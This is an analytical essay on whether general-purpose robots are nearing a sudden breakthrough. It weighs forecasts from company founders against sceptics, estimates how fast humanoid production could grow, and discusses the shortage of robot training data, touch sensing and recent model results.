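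In November Wang said that robots using GPT-6 and other new models could paint pictures and play chess without training for those tasks. To paint, a robot had to change the brush water and mix pigments. Dir.bg's *Хуманоидни роботи на Unitree вече рисуват и играят шах без предварително обучение* notes that Unitree showed videos but gave no live demonstration. Wang thinks the main problem is now precise movement, not planning. At Stanford's Movement Lab, a Unitree robot using GPT-6 Astra tidied a kitchen it had never seen, without extra training. These trials are better evidence of general ability than a dance, but a trial in one kitchen doesn't show that a robot could work in 80% of unfamiliar places.

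News reports of the October speech also confused what robots can do with how widely they are used. TechRadar described a technical breakthrough within one or two years, while Feng, in *Unitree's Wang Xingxing sees tipping point for embodied robots' mass commercial adoption*, described a tipping point for mass adoption in the same period. But Feng also reported Wang's view that a full rollout would take time and that homes would come last.

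### Founders and sceptics

Founders of companies that develop robot models mostly expect the jump in ability soon. Wang He of Galbot expects it in 2028, when robots should be able to do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training, according to Infobae's *Qué es el momento ChatGPT para los robots* (2026). Wang Qian of X Square Robot thinks it could come within about a year. AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026) quotes the head of a leading Chinese developer as saying that humanoids could do most general tasks from spoken instructions as early as 2027 but will take much longer to become useful at home. Chelsea Finn, a Stanford researcher who co-founded Physical Intelligence, was more cautious in March 2025. Her view was that AI "may be" on the cusp of a new era in robotics, as Brumfiel's *ChatGPT can help write an essay*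 (2025) reports.

These founders know their own models well, but they also have to raise money, and predicting a distant date would make that harder. Most people who expected the breakthrough to take 20 years would not have started such companies, so the founders' agreement is less informative than it looks.

The bank Barclays says robotics hasn't had its ChatGPT moment. In a note of 8 June 2026, which Wallstreetcn summarises, its analyst William Thompson argued that language models had the transformer and then GPT-3, whereas robotics still has no general design that lets a machine perceive, plan and act dependably across many places and tasks. He wrote that AI might raise a robot's reliability from about 85% to more than 95%, but that many factories would need better. Yet earlier in the year Barclays had forecast a humanoid market of about $200 billion by 2035, according to the Israeli news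 site Kikar HaShabbat.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more pessimistic. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says humanoids won't become surgeons or household butlers in two, five "or even 10 years". His main reasons are that robots are clumsy with their hands and that developers have far too little data to train them. In Toyota Research Institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, Gill Pratt, who runs the institute, says robots' "brains" are improving but warns that reasoning, data and cycles of hype remain problems.

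Goldberg spoke a year before GPT-6, so he might now be less confident about ability. But on 18 September, two weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, Barclays still expected mass deployment of general-purpose humanoids around 2035 rather than 2030.

Part of this dispute arises because most founders are predicting when robots' abilities will jump, while Barclays is predicting when robots will be in mass use. A robot could pass Wang's test in 2028 even if humanoids don't become common until 2035. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that even if robots reach the 80% level in demonstrations, reliable commercial use will take years rather than months. The remaining disagreement is about whether the ability will arrive by 2028, and the trials so far are too few and too selective to settle it.

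### How long would 100 million robots take?

Software spreads quickly because a company can copy it almost for free, whereas each robot needs motors and a battery and has to be sold. Even if robots' abilities jumped tomorrow and the world wanted 100 million humanoids, one for every person who was using ChatGPT two months after its release, companies would still have to build them.

Barclays estimates that customers installed about 15,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Barclays*. In Exame's *Unitree anuncia novo robô humanoide de 1,8 metro* (2025), Wang says that Chinese robotics companies grew by 50% to 100% on average in the first half of that year. If production starts at 15,000 and grows by a fraction g every year, the total number built after n years is

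N = 15,000 × ((1 + g)^n − 1) / g

If production doubles every year, g is 1, and N passes 100 million in the 13th year, 2037.

| Yearly growth in production | When the total reaches 100 million | Robots built in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Around the end of 2044 | 33 million |
| 100% | 2037 | 61 million |
| 132%, enough for a million robots in 2030 | 2035 | 67 million |
| 200%, roughly the growth expected for 2026 | 2033 | 98 million |

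The third row uses another of Wang's forecasts, reported in August 2025 (zhangxinyue, 2025), that shipments could reach a million a year in three to five years. In the last row, the world's factories would build about as many humanoids in 2033 as they build cars and trucks today.

The result doesn't depend much on the starting point. If China makes 100,000 humanoids in 2026, as its industry ministry expects, and production then doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in 2035 instead of 2037. If each robot served a family of three, a third as many would be enough, and production would reach that number less than two years sooner.

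Buyers would also need $2 trillion for 100 million robots at $20,000 each, the cost that many developers are aiming for. Barclays says that the sensing equipment alone can cost about $20,000 per humanoid today. A moderately dexterous hand costs about $2,000, and a humanoid needs 30 to 60 actuators, the motor units that move its joints, any of which can wear out. Broken parts have to be replaced on each robot, whereas OpenAI can correct a fault in ChatGPT for all its users at once.

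Conventional factory robots often work inside cages, whereas humanoids are meant to move among people. Barclays expects companies to demand proof that humanoids are safe, fail harmlessly and resist hackers before buying many of them. Even well-understood automation takes time to install, and a warehouse specialist quoted in The Irish Times says some projects take three years to plan. The American supermarket chain Kroger announced in November 2025 that it would close three of its eight robotic warehouses, which need many orders to pay for their equipment.

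### Better software for robots that already exist

However, a general model might be able to use existing robots instead of needing 100 million new ones. Four large makers of industrial robots, Fanuc, ABB, Yaskawa and Kuka, have well over two million machines installed. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that these companies are adopting Nvidia's simulation software and putting its small computers into their controllers. If humanoid production doubled every year from 2025, the total built wouldn't reach two million until 2032.

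Upgrading existing arms could also be much cheaper than buying humanoids. At $1,999 each, computers for two million arms would cost about $4 billion, compared with $40 billion for two million humanoids at $20,000 each. But the computer is only part of the upgrade, because many older arms have no cameras and only a simple gripper. They also work behind fences, doing jobs that are already profitable. The new controllers may therefore go mostly into new robots, and factories install about 600,000 of those a year.

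A developer could also sell one model to many robot makers. Robbyant has tested its model on 20 robots from 17 brands, according to Portfolio.hu. If a model like this worked well on all of them, an update could spread a new skill almost as fast as ChatGPT spread. A sudden jump in what existing robots can do is therefore quite plausible, whatever the production figures. But the update wouldn't add any robots, and most people would hardly notice improved robot arms inside factories.

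### One job at a time

Other observers expect gradual progress rather than a sudden breakthrough or a standstill. Goldberg thinks robots will improve one application at a time (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*). In his account, engineers make a robot good enough at one job to sell, then use the data it collects at work to improve it. His examples are Waymo's cars and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Barclays similarly expects self-driving vehicles and drones to spread first, factory automation next and general-purpose humanoids last. Some investors are already funding this approach. Atoms, a company owned by Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick, raised $1.7 billion for specialised mining and transport robots.

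In Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*, Sandesh Patnam, an investor who has backed self-driving software, says the first 90% of driving ability came fairly quickly, but the last 10% has been slow and expensive. He thinks general-purpose robots are probably even harder.

This view fits the history of robotics well, including Kiva's warehouse robots and Waymo's expansion from one city to the next. But language software also improved one job at a time, with separate programs for translation, summaries and spelling, before a single model learned to do them all. So we would expect a long run of narrow successes whether or not a general breakthrough is coming.

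The time it takes to teach a robot an unrelated job would help to distinguish narrow progress from general ability. A robot that sorts parcels will need months of new work before it can fold laundry if progress is narrow, but that time should fall sharply for many different jobs at once if general ability is arriving. AgiBot's faster installations aren't yet evidence of such a fall, because they repeat the same job.

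## Does the shortage of robot data rule out a sudden breakthrough?

Ken Goldberg expects robots to improve one job at a time because developers have far less data for training robots than for training chatbots. If a general-purpose robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and developers can only collect it slowly, a sudden breakthrough can't come in the next few years, however much investors spend. But robot models have started to do tasks for which they have little or no direct training data, so the shortage may matter less than its size suggests.

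### How Goldberg gets to 100,000 years

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or look at all the text and images used to train large vision-language models. He takes the conversion from a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots instead need data that pairs video with the motion commands that produced the movement. The largest such dataset reported held about one year of recordings, which many robots and operators had collected in just under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot dataset of comparable size would take 100,000 years.

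Goldberg considers two shortcuts and rejects both for now. Simulation works well for drones and for robots that walk or do backflips, but it is unreliable for handling objects. An error of less than a millimetre in how a gripper touches a glass can make the robot drop it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet recover exact finger movements from flat images.

Goldberg proposes gathering data from robots at work. To make those robots reliable enough for customers, he would combine learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", older methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test part by part. His company Ambi Robotics has collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about 520 per hour of recording. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, so they succeed more than 99% of the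 time, and people help when they fail. Ambi then used the data to teach its machines to stack packages, a quite different skill. Goldberg has been told that Waymo combines learning and engineering in a similar way.

He accepts that models trained almost entirely on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only how soon they will do so.

### What a larger fleet could collect

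Developers have collected data much faster since Goldberg wrote. Robbyant trained its model on 160,000 hours of material, or about 18 years, according to Portfolio.hu. People steering robots produced 50,000 of those hours. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours, or 31 years, with more than 10,000 added every week. By April 2026 the company had half a million hours, or 57 years.

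At a constant pace, the time needed to gather 100,000 years of data varies enormously:

| Who collects | Years of data collected per year | Time to reach 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The largest dataset Goldberg cites | About 1 | 100,000 years |
| Ambi Robotics, average over four years | 5.5 | 18,000 years |
| Generalist AI, late 2025 | 59 | 1,700 years |
| China's training grounds, expected for 2026 | About 1,100 | 88 years |
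| 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day | 6,700 | 15 years |
| 100,000 robots working 16 hours a day | 67,000 | 1.5 years |

A fleet of 100,000 robots is no longer far-fetched, since China's industry ministry expects the country to make that many humanoids in 2026. Finding enough varied work for them is harder. Factories already run five million industrial robots, but a robot that makes the same weld all day produces almost no new data after the first hour. General-purpose robots would produce the varied data that developers want, but they don't exist yet, so people would have to steer most of the fleet.

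Recording that much data would be expensive but possible. One hundred thousand years is 876 million hours. At an illustrative $20 an hour for an operator and equipment, the recordings would cost about $17.5 billion, roughly a third of what robotics companies raised in the first nine months of 2026 by F-Prime's count. Investors could therefore pay to close the gap in hours if they were sure that robots needed more hours of data.

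### Is an hour of robot data worth an hour of reading?

Hours are a poor unit for comparing robot data with text. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads 15,000 words in an hour. A robot that receives 50 commands a second records 180,000 of them in an hour, each with a setting for every joint, along with video from several cameras. The robot's hour contains far more data, but most moments are nearly identical to the ones before. An hour of folding the same towel is also much less useful than an hour spread over 60 kitchens.

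A robot may not need 100,000 years' worth of training data, as a chatbot does, either. Much of what chatbots learn, such as tax law or the plots of novels, doesn't help with clearing a table. Many developers also start from a vision-language model already trained on internet data. Such a model can recognise a sweet potato before it has controlled a robot, so it needs robot data mainly to learn how to move. Generalist AI instead trains its models from scratch on physical data.

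People learn to use their hands with far less than 100,000 years of practice. Robbyant's 18 years of data is equal to all the hours in a childhood, including sleep. But children start with a brain and body that evolved for handling things, and they can feel what they touch.

### Brooks's argument about touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, the founder of Rethink Robotics, objects to the kind of data that companies collect rather than the amount, because it leaves out touch. Figure and Tesla both planned to train their humanoids largely on videos of people doing tasks. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or whether an object has begun to slip.

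Brooks cites research showing that a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, about 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He also describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles, drops matches and needs about four times as long.

Brooks also argues that speech recognition, image recognition and chatbots, which some people cite as successes of learning from raw data, all depend on engineers who first worked out how to present the data. For speech, they cut the sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep compressed speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids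 with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

The match demonstration supports a weaker claim than this. Losing touch in her fingertips slowed the woman but didn't stop her from lighting the match. She could still sense force through her muscles and the rest of her hand, though, and many robots can sense less than that. Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should fund it if humanoids are about to take over.

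Developers can also start recording touch. Brooks himself praises an MIT device that fixes a touch-sensing robot hand alongside a person's hand and records movement and contact together. In China, ACE Robotics uses wearable sensors to measure how firmly shop and hotel workers grip things. If such recordings turn out to be what robots need, developers can pay for more of them, though robot hands will also need sensors good enough for the model to use what it has learned.

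### Six roboticists on data and models

Science Robotics published Goldberg's editorial alongside a summary of a debate he had moderated in May 2025 at a robotics conference in Atlanta, on the motion that data will solve robotics and automation. *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, an account by MIT CSAIL, where three of the six speakers work, describes the positions.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for training robots on data. Rus said that physics provides clean models of controlled settings, but the models' assumptions fail elsewhere. Her team records volunteers' movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cores and slices apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that programmers had previously written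 by hand.

Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that without them, engineers may build systems that work "until they suddenly don't", which is unacceptable where people could get hurt. Billard argued that language is a misleading precedent, because robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park pointed out that researchers can also use known principles of motion and force to decide which data to collect. Animesh Garg favoured combining such models with data, since robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could predict.

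The two sides were closer than the motion suggests. Even Tedrake, a leading advocate of data, thought robots would probably need both data and models, and wanted them to sense force and touch. He also said that solving robotics might take decades, so he wasn't promising a sudden breakthrough. The main dispute is about how well a robot that learns mostly from data can handle things its data doesn't contain, which experiments can test.

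### New homes

Physical Intelligence tested whether robots could do familiar chores in new homes. For *π0.5* (2025), the company recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing housework in about 100 homes. It combined these with recordings from other robots and with images and text from the web. It then told robots in three homes that were not in the training data to put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket or items in a drawer. It ran ten trials of each task and scored them by the share of steps completed. The robots did consistently well, often working for two to five minutes after a single instruction.

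A second experiment tested whether more varied training data helps. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations while keeping the amount of data the same. Performance in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

This is good evidence that a robot can transfer known tasks to new places, and it weakens the case for measuring the data gap in years. The 400 hours of housework amount to less than 17 days. They weren't enough on their own, since performance fell sharply when the researchers left out data from other robots and the web. But data from a hundred homes helped a lot, and a company can visit that many in a few months.

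### New tasks and a new body

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, went further with the company's latest named model, from April 2026, by labelling recordings with how fast the robot had worked, how well it had done and where it had made mistakes. The model could then learn from failures and clumsy attempts, and the researchers could still ask it for fast, high-quality work. In a laundry test, adding lower-quality recordings could make a model trained without these labels worse, while the model trained with them kept improving. Labelling therefore narrows the data gap a little, because developers can use recordings they would once have thrown away.

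In one test, the model had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. The researchers had recorded shirt-folding on small, light arms but never on these. The model succeeded in 80% of its attempts, and ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs. The model used a different grip from the one in its training data, approaching the cloth from straight above. If skills transfer this well in general, developers can collect data on cheap robots and use it on expensive ones.

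New tasks were harder. When the researchers told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed only part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did about as well as it had with a person.

The air fryer wasn't completely new to the model. Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they can't always tell which tasks are really new.

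Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The results on new tasks are impressive for research, but a robot that failed that often would be frustrating to live with. Wang Xingxing's test for a ChatGPT moment also uses a figure of 80%, but Wang means 80% of all the tasks someone might ask for, whereas Physical Intelligence chose which tasks to try.

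The company measured all these results itself. Customers may provide better evidence, because Physical Intelligence opened a trial service on 13 October 2026 that lets other developers run its models on their own robots. The company also invites them to upload data and adjust the model to it, which suggests that a new robot or job often still needs its own recordings.

### What more data buys

Generalist AI has tested the link between data and performance most directly. In its GEN-0 experiments, it trained models on different amounts of data, adapted them to 16 sets of tasks and measured how well they predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

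L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

L is the prediction error, D is the amount of training data, and D_c and α are constants that the researchers fit to the results for each set of tasks. The exponent α determines how quickly extra data pays off. The values below are illustrative, and the last column starts from the half a million hours that Generalist AI had in April 2026:

| α | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a fifth | Total for the larger cut |
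|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 25 times as much | 1,400 years |
| 0.3 | 10 times as much | 210 times as much | 12,000 years |
| 0.1 | 1,000 times as much | 10 million times as much | More than 500 million years |

With an exponent of 0.5, China's training grounds could record enough data in little more than a year, if the data were good, but with an exponent of 0.1, no fleet of robots could ever record enough. The shortage could therefore be a minor delay or a permanent obstacle, depending on the exponent, which has to be measured for each kind of task. Prediction error is also an imperfect measure of failure, because a robot can make a slightly wrong movement and still pick up the cup, or make a nearly perfect one and knock it over.

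In Generalist AI's results, the error was still falling as the company added data. This suggests that data still limits robotics, although the company claims that the field "is no longer limited by data". The claim makes more sense if it means that companies can now collect as much data as they are willing to pay for. But the company also found that quality and variety mattered more than volume.

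GEN-1, the company's April 2026 model, mainly improved reliability. The company reported success rates of 99% on certain tasks, up from about 64% for its previous model, after roughly an hour of robot data for each task (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). This makes robots more useful at jobs that someone has prepared them for.

The results for GEN-1.5 challenge the data argument more directly. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The researchers gave the model one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and did no further training. It succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten small training steps on five minutes of data per task, the average rose to 83%.

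The robot's success rate averaged 59% over the ten tasks. Portfolio.hu reports this as an ability to do 60% of simple tasks, which wrongly suggests that the robot had mastered six of the ten. If the robot couldn't retry and its failures were independent, it would complete a chore made of five such tasks only 7% of the time at that rate, or 39% at the higher one.

The tests show that a robot can learn a short task almost immediately, though the company didn't check that all ten tasks were absent from its training data. The company compares the result with GPT-3, which averaged roughly 45% on language tasks after a single example. ChatGPT came out two to three years after GPT-3, so the same interval would put a robot equivalent in 2028 or 2029. This is only one precedent, and the company that chose it has a model to promote. But few people outside the field predicted ChatGPT from GPT-3's modest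 scores, so GEN-1.5's 59% is not a reason to dismiss it.

### Video and simulation as substitutes

Human video would close the data gap fastest, because people can film themselves without a robot. Spirit AI has hired 1,000 people to record everyday and industrial work, and X Square has shown robots learning to handle objects from a single video of a person. In another Chinese test, a robot that couldn't reach a high cupboard watched a video of a person, then pushed a box over and tried to stand on it. Both tests produced new behaviour, but without success rates we can't tell how often the robots succeed.

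The success rates that developers publish for unfamiliar objects can be low. Nvidia tested its GR00T N1.5 model on picking up and placing ten objects that were missing from its original training. Without extra training, the model succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 0% for its predecessor. To improve on this, Nvidia adds human videos and a small number of robot demonstrations, so video reduces the need for robot data but doesn't remove it.

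Simulation has worked best for walking, as Goldberg says. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies with two, four or six legs, and it then worked on real robots it had not been trained on. Apple's HALO system, which let a humanoid work in rooms it had never mapped, also relied on skills learned in simulation.

Simulation has now produced some results for handling objects too. The Chinese company DexForce uses it to prepare machines for certain precision jobs in six to eight hours, with reported accuracy above 99.9%. A factory can control which parts arrive and where they lie, so this is evidence of reliability at a known task. Generalist AI found that GEN-1.5 could copy some demonstrations recorded entirely in simulation, although its training had included no simulated data. Neither result shows that simulation can replace experience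 in real, cluttered homes, but Goldberg's view that simulation can't teach robots to handle objects now looks too general.

### Which form of the argument survives

The shortage of data does not mean that general-purpose robots must wait until 100,000 years of recordings have been collected. Companies already collect data dozens of times faster than the rate that figure assumes, and robots have worked in unfamiliar homes after training on a few hundred hours of housework and a lot of other data. General models such as GPT-6 Astra, which the Stanford robot used to tidy a kitchen, may further reduce the amount of robot data needed.

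The argument from data shortage is much stronger when limited to the unusual situations that make robots' work unreliable, such as a wet plate stuck to another or a drawer that jams. Robots lack examples of these situations, which differ from home to home, and more recordings of ordinary towels don't supply them. This would explain why success drops from above 90% to between 60% and 80% on new tasks, and the same problem delayed self-driving cars. Goldberg's remedy still makes sense, because robots at work meet unusual situations nobody would think to stage in a training hall.

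Even this version doesn't rule out a jump that looks sudden to the public. Small gains at each step multiply over a long chore, so customers would see a useless robot become worth trying even though researchers had seen steady improvement. The robot could still fail too often for anyone to leave it unsupervised, and removing the remaining failures would take many more examples of unusual situations. The shortage of data is therefore a better argument against dependable robots arriving suddenly than against a sudden jump in the range of tasks robots can attempt.

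Brooks's argument has also not been refuted for jobs that depend on feel. A robot can fold a towel with simple grippers and an error of a centimetre or more, so folding laundry doesn't test the argument. A fair test would give the same robot a job like picking a single match out of a full box, with and without touch sensors, after equal amounts of training.
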